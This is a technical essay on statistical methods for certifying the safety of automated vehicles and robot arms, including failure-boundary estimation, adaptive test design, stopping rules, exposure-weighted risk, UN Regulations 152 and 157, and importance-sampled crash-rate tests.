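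*Learning Capability Boundaries of Vehicle Perception under Adverse Weather* (2026) maps the weather conditions in which a car's object detection stays good enough, measured by F1, a score that combines missed objects and false alarms. It also reports the smallest change in weather that would reach the boundary. But it places the boundary using the mean of a Gaussian process, with a fixed length scale of 0.24 on rescaled axes, so the result is a best guess with no margin for uncertainty.

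*A Hough transform approach to safety-aware scalar field mapping using Gaussian Processes* (2026) uses a more cautious method, which certifies a point as safe only if the upper confidence bound is below the threshold. As long as the bounds hold, the method never certifies an unsafe point, though it may leave out safe points near the boundary. It uses noisy measurements of a continuous quantity, not pass or fail labels.

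### Certifying the neighbourhood of a passed test

The University of Michigan's Behavioral Competency Test makes the assumption about nearby conditions explicit. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe the method in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I* (October 2026). An earlier version, *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), called it the Driver Licensing Test. A separate Michigan test estimates an overall crash rate.

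The competency test assumes that a vehicle that passes one case will very probably pass similar ones. Each passed case therefore certifies a neighbourhood around it, with a radius of 1 divided by the risk of the case, so harder cases cover less ground. The method's confidence is

1 − ∫ P(failure at x, given the passes) q(x) dx,

where the integral runs over the covered region, the union of all the neighbourhoods. The weights q(x) are larger for easier conditions. The assessor adds cases until the confidence exceeds a target.

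The worked example is a cut-in, described by the initial gap and the relative speed of the two cars. The risk depends on how hard the tested vehicle must brake to avoid a collision. The method excludes "trivial" cases, which need less than 0.27 m/s² of braking, and "infeasible" cases, which need more than 7.06 m/s². *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tests Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, on 36 simulated cases between those limits. It runs each case three times and reports no collisions in the 108 runs. The paper gives a 95% confidence level for its choice of cases.

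The formula doesn't support that figure. In the cut-in example, Liu and colleagues set the probability of no hidden failure near a passed case to 1. The failure probability inside every neighbourhood is then zero, so the confidence is 100% after a single pass, however small its neighbourhood. Gaps between neighbourhoods don't lower the confidence, because the integral leaves them out. Some other calculation must have led to 36 cases and 95%, perhaps one based on how much of the space the cases cover.

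The evidence for a value of 1 is weak. Three runs without a failure are consistent with a failure rate of up to 63% in the case itself, and they are even weaker evidence about neighbouring cases. Repeated runs of the same case can also give different results. In a scenario where an oncoming car strays into the lane, Autoware collided in 109 of 153 runs, spread over 37 of the 51 cases. If each case had given the same result in all three runs, those 37 cases would have produced 111 collisions, so at least one case had both passes and failures.

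Autoware's other results show that failures can be rare among many passes. It passed 6 of the 14 competencies, and it failed the unprotected left turn because of 7 collisions in 273 runs. Each case was run three times, so the collisions came from three to seven of the 91 cases. Had the team run only 36 cases, chosen at random, it would have had a 3% to 22% chance of missing every collision and passing Autoware on the turn, depending on how many cases had collisions.

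Some cut-in cases may also have been easier than their labels indicate. At least 43 of the runs were labelled "high-risk", which means a required deceleration of 4.41 m/s² or more. But when Liu and colleagues analysed the braking, they found that only one run had needed that much, and nearly all had needed less than 2 m/s². The two calculations may differ, but if they are comparable, the tests included very few difficult cut-ins.

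Leaving out trivial cases assumes that nothing goes wrong in them, but Liu and colleagues cite a finding that over 90% of automated-vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. The Autoware simulations also couldn't have revealed a failure to recognise an object, like the one suspected in NHTSA's BMW tests, because they gave the software the true positions of other road users.

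The 108 clean runs support a weaker claim that doesn't depend on neighbourhoods. If the cases were a random sample and the runs were independent, the 95% upper limit on the average failure rate over the sampled conditions is 2.7%. If the three repeats of a case always agree, only 36 of the results are independent and the limit is 8.0%. To make a claim about each neighbourhood, the assessor would need an upper limit on the failure probability at its centre and a justified maximum for how fast that probability can rise with distance from the centre.

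### Calibrating a threshold on held-out runs

Other methods allow a classifier of any shape and use fresh data to control its errors. A *support vector machine*, for example, separates passes from failures by the widest possible margin. *An efficient, accurate, and interpretable machine learning method* (2026) uses one to learn a curved failure boundary, with no guarantee on the boundary itself, and then estimates how much of the input space lies on the wrong side of it.

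Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2023), in *Probabilistic Safety Regions Via Finite Families of Scalable Classifiers*, add one. They call a classifier *scalable* if adjusting a single parameter shrinks or grows the region it classifies as safe. Almost any classifier qualifies, because the assessor can move the threshold on its score. Suppose a higher score means a condition looks safer. The assessor trains the classifier on some runs, then scores n others held out from training. The threshold is the r-th highest score among the held-out failures, and the safe region contains all conditions that score above it. With r = 1, the region excludes every held-out failure.

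The guarantee is that, with confidence 1 − Δ,

P(the condition is in the region and the run fails) ≤ ε,

provided that

Σ (from i = 0 to r − 1) C(n, i) ε^i (1 − ε)^(n − i) ≤ Δ.

To see why, let t be the threshold at which the probability on the left is exactly ε. (If no threshold gives a value that high, every region meets the bound.) The assessor's region is too large only if the chosen threshold is below t, which requires fewer than r held-out runs to be failures that score above t. Each held-out run has probability ε of being such a failure, so their number follows a binomial distribution, and the sum is the chance of getting fewer than r.

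This is the same sum as in the exact binomial limit for repeated runs at one condition, so an ε of 1% at 95% confidence again requires 299 runs with r = 1, and more with a larger r. The guarantee holds for any shape of failure curve and any quality of classifier, although a poor classifier gives a small region. An assessor who calibrates several classifiers on the same runs and keeps the best has to divide Δ among them. With nine candidates and r = 1, the requirement rises from 299 runs to 517.

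*Conformal prediction* is an older, related method that also sets a threshold from held-out scores. Carlevaro, Alamo and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Predictions for Probabilistically Robust Scalable Machine Learning Classification*, connect the two methods through a "conformal safety set", in which the probability of a wrong and possibly unsafe label is at most ε. The basic conformal argument assumes that the n held-out runs and the next run come from the same source in random order, so the next run is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places in the ranking. The chance that it is a failure scoring above the r-th highest held-out failure is therefore at most r / (n + 1).

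With r = 1, a limit of 1% then requires only 99 held-out runs. Fewer runs are enough because the guarantee is weaker, since this 1% is an average over all the held-out sets the assessor might have drawn. If a car fails in more than 1% of runs overall, about 37% of those sets would give a region whose risk exceeds 1%. The assessor has only one set, so the version with a stated confidence is the better basis for a certificate.

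Carlevaro and colleagues tried their method on simulated platoons, in which vehicles follow each other closely and the leader brakes. They used 20,000 runs with varying speeds, gaps, braking forces and communication faults. For ε of 1% they calibrated on 10,320 runs, which corresponds to a Δ of one in a million. Yet they report collision probabilities of 2% to 4% on the test data for 15 of the 27 classifier settings at this ε. Chance can't plausibly explain that, but the table may give collisions as a share of the runs inside the region, a share the theorem doesn't limit.

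### Guarantees on average and at each condition

The paper's wording can cause this confusion, because it once describes the guarantee as the probability of failure given that a condition is in the region. The theorem limits the joint probability that a condition is in the region and the run fails, which is smaller. If the region contains 10% of all runs, a joint limit of 1% allows a failure rate of up to 10% inside it.

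Written as an average, the guarantee is

∫ p(x) w(x) dx ≤ ε, with the integral taken over the safe region,

where w(x) describes how often each condition occurs in the held-out runs. A high failure probability at some conditions is acceptable if those conditions are rare or if others make up for them. Take the invented car from the braking example, with speeds spread evenly between 20 and 80 km/h, and suppose the assessor knows its failure curve exactly. A limit of 1% can then mean any of the following:

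| What is at most 1% | Highest speed in the region (km/h) | Failure probability at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a run is in the region and fails | 53.5 | 7.1% |
| Average failure rate inside the region | 46.9 | 3.3% |
| Failure probability at every speed in the region | 36.7 | 1% |

Only the last row is a safety boundary with a tolerance of 1%. The calibrated region extends almost 17 km/h beyond that boundary because the many safe runs at low speed offset the failures near the top of the region. If the car's software always chose the fastest speed in the region, it would drive at 53.5 km/h and fail in 7.1% of runs. The calibration would have been correct, but the software would have changed how often each speed occurs. Weighted calibration can correct for some such changes.

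Unmeasured conditions cause the same problem, as in the earlier example of steady and uneven approaches. A region defined without regard to time of day can meet the 1% limit even if the car fails in 20% of night runs, as long as few runs are at night.

Better calibration can't turn the average into a guarantee at each condition without a further assumption. Suppose a procedure certifies a car at every speed up to 60 km/h, and a second car is identical except that it always fails within a tiny range of speeds around 50 km/h. If one run in 100,000 falls in that range, 299 held-out runs will include such a speed only 0.3% of the time. Otherwise the two cars produce the same data, so the procedure certifies both. To rule out the second car, the assessor must assume something that links nearby speeds, such as a kernel, a maximum rate of change or monotonicity.

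Without such an assumption, the assessor can still calibrate separately for groups of conditions, such as day and night. Each group then has its own guarantee but needs its own 299 held-out runs, so with many small groups, the total number of runs approaches that of testing every condition separately.

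## Choosing which test to run next

Calibrating separately for many groups of conditions can take more runs than an assessor can carry out, so the choice of runs matters. In *adaptive* testing, the assessor chooses each run after seeing the earlier results. This can save many runs, but it affects what the assessor can conclude from the results.

A run with an almost certain result provides little information about the curve's midpoint, the speed at which the car fails half the time. Suppose the assessor wants to know whether the midpoint is 75 km/h, as it is for the invented car in the braking example, or 65 km/h. At 36.7 km/h, the car would pass 99% of the time if the midpoint were 75 and 97% if it were 65, so a pass there is barely any evidence for one over the other. At 75 km/h, the chances of a pass would be 50% and 23%, so either result would be stronger evidence.

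The weight p(1 − p) captures this difference. If the assessor already knows the slope b1, n runs at one speed give the midpoint a standard error of about

1 / (b1 √(n p(1 − p))).

A hundred runs at 75 km/h give a standard error of 1.7 km/h. Matching that at 36.7 km/h would take about 2,500 runs. Slow runs are still worth making because only they can directly reveal failures at low speed, such as the BMW's at 10 km/h.

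### The up-and-down rule

The most informative speeds depend on the failure curve, which the assessor doesn't know at the start. Explosives researchers have the same problem when they drop weights from various heights onto samples and record whether each sample explodes. Dixon and Mood published a simple solution, the *up-and-down* rule, in 1948. *Asymptotic properties of adaptive designs through differentiability in quadratic mean* (Christensen, Stoltenberg and Hjort, 2023) reports that NATO and the US Department of Defense use it.

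Applied to braking, the rule raises the speed by a fixed step after each pass and lowers it by the same step after each failure. With steps of 10 km/h from a start at 60, the invented car might produce this sequence:

| Run | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed (km/h) | 60 | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 | 80 | 90 |
| Result | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass | pass | pass | fail |

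*Binary Response and Single Stress Factor Test Methods* (Burke and Truett, 2017) describes a version for testing armour. The tester stops after a preset number of passes and the same number of failures, typically three or five of each, then averages that many of the highest passing speeds and lowest failing speeds. With three of each, the car's estimated midpoint is 76.7 km/h, close to the true 75. A logistic curve fitted to the eight runs gives the same midpoint but puts the 1% boundary at 50 km/h, where the car actually fails 5% of the time.

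### Precision at 50% and at 1%

More runs near the midpoint would not fix this efficiently. The table gives approximate standard errors for the invented car after 100 runs, divided between two speeds:

| Runs and speeds | Chance of failure | Standard error of the 50% point (km/h) | Standard error of the 1% point (km/h) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 at 71.6 km/h, 50 at 78.4 | 40% and 60% | 1.7 | 19.3 |
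| 50 at 62.1 km/h, 50 at 87.9 | 18% and 82% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| 76 at 55 km/h, 24 at 95 | 8% and 92% | 3.5 | 5.8 |

Runs close to the midpoint locate it well but give little information about the slope, and an error in the slope matters more the further the assessor extrapolates. The last row shows the best possible design for the 1% point if the curve is logistic, but that design includes no runs near 36.7 km/h and relies entirely on the assumed curve to extrapolate to that speed.

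The middle row is the *D-optimal* design, which makes the joint confidence region for the two coefficients as small as possible. It does this by maximising the determinant of the information matrix. With speed as the only condition, the determinant is

(Σ w_i) × Σ w_i (v_i − v̄)²,

where w_i is the weight of run i and v̄ is the weighted mean speed. The first factor favours runs with uncertain results, and the second favours speeds that are far apart.

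In a sequential version, software refits the curve after each run and picks the speed that would increase the determinant most. After the eight runs above, that speed is about 86 km/h, where the fitted curve predicts an 85% chance of failure. Under the up-and-down rule, the next speed would be 80 km/h. A simulator can run such tests freely, but on a track the vehicle would often fail at high speed, which a test team may not accept.

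The software needs a first set of results that overlap, because results without overlap have no finite best-fitting curve. Barry Neyer's 1994 procedure therefore searches for overlap before switching to D-optimal choices. *Gonogo* (2020), a guide to test software, explains that a later procedure called 3pod adopted the same D-optimal phase. 3pod can then add a third phase that focuses on a chosen point of the curve. In simulations by Burke and Truett, the search for overlap took a median of 8 to 12 runs, depending on the scenario.

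Burke and Truett also give two examples of how testing near the midpoint makes estimates away from it less precise. The Langlie procedure, which chooses each level by averaging earlier ones, gave an 80% interval 36 feet per second wide for the speed at which half the projectiles penetrate the armour. For the speed at which 10% penetrate, the interval was 150 feet per second wide. A 28-run 3pod test that aimed its last ten shots at the 10% point gave intervals of 56 for the 50% point and 71 for the 10% point. These are single invented examples, but they fit the pattern in the table.

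Other rules target a lower failure probability from the start. In a *biased-coin* design, the speed drops one step after a failure. After a pass, it rises one step with probability p0 / (1 − p0) and otherwise stays the same. A step up and a step down are then equally likely at the boundary. With a tolerance of p0 = 1%, the speed rises after one pass in 99 on average, so climbing five steps takes about 500 passes.

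### Searching in several dimensions

These procedures almost always vary a single condition. With several, a Gaussian process can guide the search for a *level set*, the conditions at which a predicted quantity equals a chosen threshold. A rule called Straddle gives each candidate test x the score

βσ(x) − |μ(x) − c|,

where μ(x) is the predicted value, σ(x) its standard deviation, c the threshold and β the weight on exploration. The tester runs the candidate with the highest score and updates the model.

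Suppose a car passes if it stays at least 1 m from everything else, and β is 0.5. A test with a predicted distance of 1.2 m and a standard deviation of 0.2 m scores −0.1. A second test, with a predicted distance of 4 m and a standard deviation of 3 m, scores −1.5 because it is probably far from the boundary, despite its high uncertainty. A third, with a predicted distance of 1.5 m and a standard deviation of 1.5 m, has the highest score, 0.25.

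In *Towards Scalable Coverage-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), Tu, Suo and colleagues used Straddle in a framework called GUARD. They tested a motion planner from 2019 in ten simulated scenarios, such as cut-ins and motorway merges, each with five adjustable parameters. Each search had 1,000 tests. The first 200 were run where the statistical model's predictions were least certain, and Straddle chose the rest. GUARD then labelled a condition as passing or failing if the model gave that result a probability of at least 70%, and as unknown otherwise.

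On average, GUARD classified 94% of the parameter space and found 59% of the failing region. Of the space it labelled as passing, 5.9% failed. Dividing the space into a grid and testing randomly chosen cells found 25% of the failing region, and 18.9% of the space labelled as passing failed. The share of space wrongly labelled as passing was at least 16% for every method in the comparison other than GUARD. To check so many predictions, Tu and colleagues interpolated between simulations on a fine grid, so the percentages include some interpolation error.

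GUARD was a clear improvement, but its passing region is not a conservative safe set, because a 70% probability requires the predicted distance to be only 0.52 standard deviations above the threshold, compared with 1.645 for 95%. Raising the required probability would make the labels more cautious but leave more of the space unknown. GUARD also modelled the distance rather than just pass or fail labels. With only those labels, a search for the 1% boundary would mostly collect passes, and each pass would change the model very little.

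Tu and colleagues found that the choice of scoring rule made surprisingly little difference. Rules designed to find the worst failures came within two percentage points of Straddle on balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on passing and failing conditions. The researchers suggest this happened because the failing regions were so small that even the worst failures lay close to a boundary.

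### ROBOGATE's two rounds of tests

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026), a large robotics study, uses simpler bins again. It describes a framework for testing robot arms in simulation before deployment. Kim is the framework's vendor, so the study reports a company's results for its own product.

In the first round, two arms each made 10,000 attempts to pick up and place an object. Kim spread these 20,000 runs evenly across the test conditions with Latin hypercube sampling, which divides each condition's range into as many slices as there are runs and uses every slice once. Kim varied eight conditions for the Franka Panda arm, including friction, the object's mass and the number of obstacles. Kim then divided the range of each continuous condition into ten bins and looked for bins in which the arm succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. In the second round, only the Franka arm made more attempts, with 10,000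 runs within the ranges of those bins.

Kim reports that the extra runs raised the AUC of a logistic model of the Franka's failures from 0.754 to 0.780. The AUC is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen failed run a higher risk than a randomly chosen successful one. But the model fitted with the extra runs had twice as much data, and the two figures may come from different mixes of easy and hard tests. Kim also compares the strategies at an equal budget of 20,000 runs, but the score for evenly spread runs is the same 0.754 reported for the first round alone, and the score for boundary runs alone is an estimate. The study therefore doesn't establish how much of the gain came from choosing runs near the boundary.

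A second logistic model uses only friction f and mass m in kilograms. Written for the probability of failure, it is

logit p = 1.469 − 3.691f + 0.419m + 1.400fm.

Setting p to one half gives the friction at which the arm fails half the time:

f = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m).

The formula gives a friction of 0.43 for a 0.1 kg object and 0.82 for a 1 kg object, although Kim's text gives 0.62 for the latter. The result passes 1.2, the highest friction tested, at about 1.4 kg and reaches 2.6 at 2 kg. For objects heavier than about 1.4 kg, the formula implies only that the arm fails more than half the time at every friction tested.

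Kim also suggests operating limits of friction above 0.49 and mass below 0.94 kg. At both limits, the friction and mass model predicts a 67% chance of failure. The friction limit is where success reaches 50% on average over all the masses tested, so it is too low for heavy objects. The model also has no boundary for a 1% tolerance in the tested range, because its lowest predicted failure probability there is about 5%, for the lightest objects at the highest friction.

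### The pass rate of chosen tests

The Franka arm succeeded in 33.3% of tests in the first round, 63.9% in the second and 48.6% across both. Only the choice of tests differed between rounds, with the same arm and controller used in both. None of these figures estimates how often the arm would succeed in a factory, where friction, mass and obstacles occur in different proportions.

In an up-and-down test, every failure lowers the speed of the next run and every pass raises it. In a long test, an excellent car and a poor one therefore both fail about half their runs, but at different speeds, so the share of failed runs doesn't estimate the failure rate in operation. Estimating that rate requires the failure curve and the exposure distribution, which describes how often each condition occurs in operation. Winkelmann and colleagues gave this as a reason for testing their search method on boundaries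 and not on overall risk.

The choice of tests can also shift a fitted boundary if the model leaves out conditions. Kim's model includes only friction and mass, so it averages over the other six conditions as they were mixed in the two rounds of tests. Every test in the second round included at least one obstacle, for example, while some in the first had none. A different second round could have given a different formula for the same arm.

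### What adaptive choice does to the fit

If the model includes every condition that matters, adaptive choice leaves the likelihood valid. The probability of the whole record is a product over the runs of

P(choosing x_i, given the earlier runs) × P(result y_i, given x_i).

The first factor depends on the testing rule and not on the curve's coefficients, so it affects neither which curve fits best nor a Bayesian posterior.

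This argument holds only if the tester chooses runs using only the recorded conditions and results, and perhaps a random number. Suppose the tester drives more slowly when it rains but doesn't record the rain. The slow runs are then mostly wet and the fast ones mostly dry, so the fitted curve understates the effect of speed, and the tester can't correct this from the recorded speeds alone.

Confidence limits need more than a valid likelihood, because they describe what would happen over repeated test campaigns, and the test speeds would differ between campaigns. Christensen and colleagues prove that the usual normal approximation still holds in large samples if, among other conditions, the average information per run converges to an invertible matrix. They show that the up-and-down rule meets this requirement for logit and probit curves. A reversed rule that raises the speed after each failure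 would not, because the speed would eventually keep moving in one direction and every run would give the same result.

They also apply the theorem to the Robbins–Monro procedure, which takes ever smaller steps towards a target. That application looks doubtful for a curve with two unknown coefficients, because the runs concentrate near a single speed and can't determine the slope there, so the limiting matrix has no inverse. Christensen and colleagues say it is an open question whether the theorem applies to the original Langlie procedure. Christensen later proved in *Revisiting the Langlie procedure* (2024) that the procedure's test levels converge with probability zero, so the analyst can't use the last level as an estimate and has to rely on an assumed curve.

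Large-sample theory gives little assurance after only 30 runs. Christensen and Novik (2026), in *Stop using limiting stimuli as a measure of sensitivities of energetic materials*, simulated three adaptive methods on six shapes of curve. They found that none gave 90% intervals with satisfactory coverage after 30 runs, and they recommend about 100 runs for an interval that users can trust. Even with 100 runs, the intervals from the up-and-down rule became unreliable when the true curve was far from the assumed one, especially at the 10% and 90% points. They tested no target below 10%, so their results do not support a limit at 1%.

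An assessor can check a planned test procedure by simulating it several thousand times on each of a range of plausible failure curves and counting how often the final limit exceeds the true boundary. If this happens in more than a fraction Δ of the simulations for any curve, the limit needs a larger margin.

### Deciding when to stop

The simulated procedure has to include the stopping rule, because that rule can change the result. In a UN test for explosives, for example, the tester starts with a high friction load and lowers it after each explosion until six trials in a row produce none. The lowest load that caused an explosion is the material's "limiting" load, and the material counts as sensitive if this is below 80 newtons. The UN manual allows extra loads between the standard ones "if necessary". When Christensen and Novik tested the explosive PETN, the standard loads gave a limit of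 80 newtons, which makes it insensitive, while using every intermediate load gave 48, which makes it sensitive.

The same rule would be dangerous for cars. Suppose an assessor starts the invented car at 100 km/h, slows down after each failure and accepts the first speed at which the car passes six runs without a failure. With steps of 10 km/h, the median accepted speed is 50 km/h. With steps of 2 km/h, the median is 64 km/h, a speed at which the car fails 21% of the time. Smaller steps give the car more chances to pass six times by luck before it reaches a safe speed.

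Repeatedly checking a confidence limit also raises the chance of accepting an unsafe car. To show with 95% confidence that a car fails in less than 1% of runs, an assessor can commit in advance to one of three plans: 299 runs with no failures, 473 with at most one, or 628 with at most two. An assessor who instead starts with the first plan and continues to the second and third if necessary would accept a car with a failure rate of exactly 1% about 9.3% of the time, nearly twice the intended 5%.

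One correction is to plan the three checks in advance and divide Δ among them. With equal shares, the first check requires 408 clean runs instead of 299.

Another is a one-sided form of Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which lets the assessor check the results after every run. The assessor starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.999/0.99 after each pass and by 0.001/0.01 after each failure, and accepts the car if the score reaches 20. These ratios compare a car that fails 0.1% of the time with one that fails 1% of the time, and the assessor must choose both rates before testing. If the true failure rate is 1% or more and the runs are independent, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however long the test continues. A car that never fails is accepted after 332 runs, 33 more than the fixed test requires. Each failure divides the score by ten, and it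 takes about 255 passes to recover.

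## From a boundary to average risk and an approval decision

A car that passes such a test has shown a low failure rate only under the tested conditions. An authority deciding whether to approve the car also needs to know how often it will fail across all the situations it meets on the road. A safety boundary doesn't give that rate, and a car with the better boundary can have the higher average risk.

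### Weighting the failure curve by exposure

Suppose a car meets stationary obstacles at various speeds. The chance that an encounter happens within a narrow band of speeds and ends in failure is the share of encounters in that band multiplied by the failure probability there. Adding up all the bands gives the average failure probability per encounter:

R = ∫ p(x) e(x) dx,

where e(x) is the exposure distribution. Multiplying R by the number of encounters per kilometre gives failures per kilometre.

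Take two invented systems and a tolerance of 1%:

| Speed (km/h) | Share of encounters | Failure rate of system A | Failure rate of system B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 40 | 80% | 0.9% | 0.1% |
| 40 to 60 | 15% | 0.9% | 1.5% |
| 60 to 80 | 5% | 2% | 4% |
| Average, R | | 0.955% | 0.505% |

System A stays within the tolerance up to 60 km/h and B only up to 40 km/h, so A has the better boundary. But A fails almost twice as often overall, because most encounters are slow and A fails nine times as often as B at low speed. On a faster route, with 20%, 30% and 50% of encounters in the three speed bands, A fails less often than B, in 1.45% of encounters compared with 2.47%.

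R also gives a gentle bump the same weight as a fatal crash. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) defines risk as crash probability times consequence times exposure, integrated over all the scenarios the system is designed for. If a failure in the three bands causes 1, 5 and 20 units of harm respectively, A causes 34 units per 1,000 encounters on the original route and B causes 52, even though B fails less often.

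All three factors are needed. Cellina and colleagues had no exposure data for their injury estimates, so they warn against reading these estimates as the injury risk in real traffic.

An assessor can also estimate R without fitting a curve, by drawing test conditions at random from the exposure distribution. If 299 such runs all pass, the binomial upper limit on R is 1% at 95% confidence. But on the original route, only about 15 of those runs would be above 60 km/h, and 15 passes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 18% at those speeds.

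### Turning a limit into an operating restriction

A developer can use a conservative limit as a speed cap. Suppose the limit for a 1% tolerance is 47 km/h at 95% confidence, and the software never exceeds it. If the limit is valid and failures become more likely with speed, the failure probability is at most 1% at every permitted speed. The average risk R is a weighted average of these probabilities, so it is also at most 1%, whatever the mix of permitted speeds. This is useful because data on exposure are often poor.

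The resulting bound can be loose. If the hypothetical car from the braking example drove at speeds spread evenly between 20 km/h and its true 1% boundary of 36.7 km/h, it would fail in only 0.43% of encounters.

The cap changes the exposure distribution. If system B slows to 40 km/h wherever it would otherwise go faster, all its encounters move into the slowest band and R falls to 0.1%. If a human takes over above 40 km/h instead, the human handles one encounter in five, and the risk of the whole trip depends partly on how well that person drives.

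The limit may also be wrong, with probability up to Δ. Let p_max be the highest average failure probability the car could have in that case. Over many repetitions of the testing and certification, the average risk is then at most

(1 − Δ) p0 + Δ p_max.

With a tolerance of 1%, 95% confidence and nothing known about p_max except that it can't exceed 100%, this comes to 5.95%. Most of that comes from doubt about the limit, so tightening the tolerance to 0.001% would reduce it only to about 5%. A wrong limit is often only slightly wrong. For the invented car, a limit 5 km/h too high allows a failure probability of 1.8%, which would make the combined figure 1.04%. But the assessor needs some evidence about how steeply the failure probability rises beyond the limit before using the smaller figure.

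### Two runs per set-up in UN Regulation 152

Some approval rules count passes directly, without using the curve or the exposure distribution. UN Regulation 152, as reproduced by the Australian Department of Infrastructure, requires a car to pass twice in each set-up (one target type at one speed and one load) and allows one repeat.

After two clean runs, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 1 − √0.05, or about 78%. An authority that knows only that the car passed the set-up, perhaps using the repeat, can rule out failure rates above 86%.

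The regulation also caps the failures in each category of target. For passenger cars, the caps work out as follows:

| Target | Set-ups | Planned runs | Permitted share of failed runs | Most failures allowed | Chance that a car failing 10% of runs meets the count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 10 | 20 | 10% | 2 | 58% |
| Pedestrian | 6 | 12 | 10% | 1 | 62% |
| Bicycle | 6 | 12 | 20% | 3 | 84% |

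The last column assumes that runs are independent and that the failure rate is the same in every set-up. Even a car with a 20% chance of failing each bicycle run would have a 49% chance of meeting the required count for bicycle runs. A passenger car tested at 60 km/h may also hit the bicycle at up to 40 km/h and still pass.

There is another safeguard besides the counts. After a failure that the test set-up doesn't explain, the testing body may try other speeds in the regulated range, so it is risky for a manufacturer to tune a car only to the listed speeds. On the other hand, manufacturers may replace some of the car and pedestrian tests with validated simulations, as long as at least 30% of the required tests are physical. If a simulation has no randomness, running it again gives the same result and adds no new information.

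Cellina and colleagues found that emergency braking in production cars sometimes failed to intervene in runs within the regulation's limits, so approval evidently doesn't rule out such failures. The drivers' uneven approaches may partly explain the failures.

### The careful driver in UN Regulation 157

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself within its lane. Op den Camp and de Gelder summarise one clause as forbidding the system to cause collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable. Applying this clause when another car cuts in requires deciding which collisions are preventable.

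The regulation's guidance sets the standard using a model of a competent and careful driver. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then builds up to a deceleration of 0.774 g (7.6 m/s²) over 0.6 seconds. The automated system should avoid any collision that this driver would have avoided.

The original 2020 text also has a formula for cut-ins by a slower car. The system must avoid a collision if, when the other car enters the lane, the time to collision in seconds is greater than

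v / (2 × 6) + 0.35,

where v is the closing speed in m/s. The other car must keep a constant speed, and its sideways movement must have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. The first term comes from braking at 6 m/s². Losing a closing speed of v at that rate takes v²/12 metres, and dividing by v turns the distance into a time. The 0.35 seconds allow for a delay.

At a closing speed of 20 m/s, the formula gives 2.02 seconds, or a gap of 40 m. The cars have already closed 14 m during the 0.72 seconds of visible movement, so the total distance from the moment the danger becomes visible is about 55 m. The careful driver needs almost exactly the same distance.

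This boundary is normative. It describes where a system ought to avoid a crash, so test results can't change it. If the regulators had assumed braking at 5 m/s², the boundary would be at 47 m instead of 40 m, but every car would be just as safe as before. A particular system's own 1% boundary might be at 30 m, which is better than the rule requires, or at 50 m, which is worse. Estimating it requires test runs and a confidence limit, as for any other failure curve.

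The driver model is also open to dispute. Op den Camp and de Gelder call the question of which collisions a safe and competent human could prevent "an important research topic".

### Michigan's crash-rate test

The University of Michigan's Driving Intelligence Test estimates average risk directly, as a crash rate per mile, by having the tested software drive laps in simulated traffic. Its companion, the competency test, certifies the region around each passed case.

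Testing in ordinary simulated traffic would take too long. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 crashes per million miles, so a car would have to drive about a million miles without a crash to show with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than they do. The test therefore makes dangerous behaviour by other drivers much more common and corrects for this afterwards, a technique called *importance sampling*.

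Let q(x) be the distribution of situations in the test and e(x) the one in normal traffic. The average risk doesn't change if the formula is multiplied and divided by q(x):

R = ∫ p(x) e(x) dx = ∫ p(x) [e(x) / q(x)] q(x) dx.

The assessor can therefore draw n runs from q, multiply each failure label y_i by a weight and take the average:

R ≈ (1/n) Σ W(x_i) y_i, with W(x) = e(x) / q(x).

Suppose another driver makes a dangerous manoeuvre in one lap out of 100,000 in normal traffic and in one out of ten in the test. Each test lap with the manoeuvre then has a weight of 1/10,000. If 1,000 test laps include 100 of these manoeuvres and the car crashes in 40 of them, the estimated risk from this manoeuvre is 40 × 0.0001 / 1,000, or 4 crashes per million laps. In normal traffic, one such crash would occur every 250,000 laps on average.

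A lap contains many decisions by other drivers, so Liu and colleagues compute its weight as a product over the time steps:

W = Π P(u_k | s_k) / q(u_k | s_k).

Here s_k is the traffic situation at step k, u_k is what the other drivers do next, P is the probability of those actions in normal traffic and q is their probability in the test. At each dangerous moment, the testing software selects the vehicle that poses the greatest threat and changes only that vehicle's behaviour. It rates each possible manoeuvre by multiplying how common it is by how likely it is to cause a crash. It estimates the likelihood of a crash using a model of human driving in place of the unknown software under test.

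Part II of the study also applied this test to Autoware.Universe. About 3,500 laps took 936 hours of computing. Liu and colleagues estimate 3.01 crashes per thousand miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. The laps also revealed faults that the fixed scenarios had not, such as a replanning error that left the car stuck in a roundabout when another vehicle was in a particular position. The developers have since fixed this error.

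### What the crash rate assumes

The weighted estimate is correct on average only if every situation that could cause a crash in normal traffic can also occur in the test. Liu and colleagues describe q as a mixture of normal behaviour and dangerous manoeuvres, which would satisfy this condition. But their printed formula contains only the dangerous part, multiplied by 3,000, so its probabilities add up to 3,000 instead of 1. If the software also left out normal behaviour at those moments, the test would miss any crash that follows a manoeuvre the human model classifies as harmless. Autoware doesn't react like a human. For example, when it had the right of way in a roundabout, it waited until an aggressive driver was already in its path.

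Large weights are a problem even when the mixture is right. In the invented example, suppose one more crash follows a manoeuvre that the test didn't make more common, so its weight is 1. That crash counts as much as 10,000 of the others and raises the estimate from 4 crashes per million laps to about 1,000 per million. Until such a crash happens, the estimate can look stable and still be far too low. An assessor should therefore report how much of the total comes from the few largest weights.

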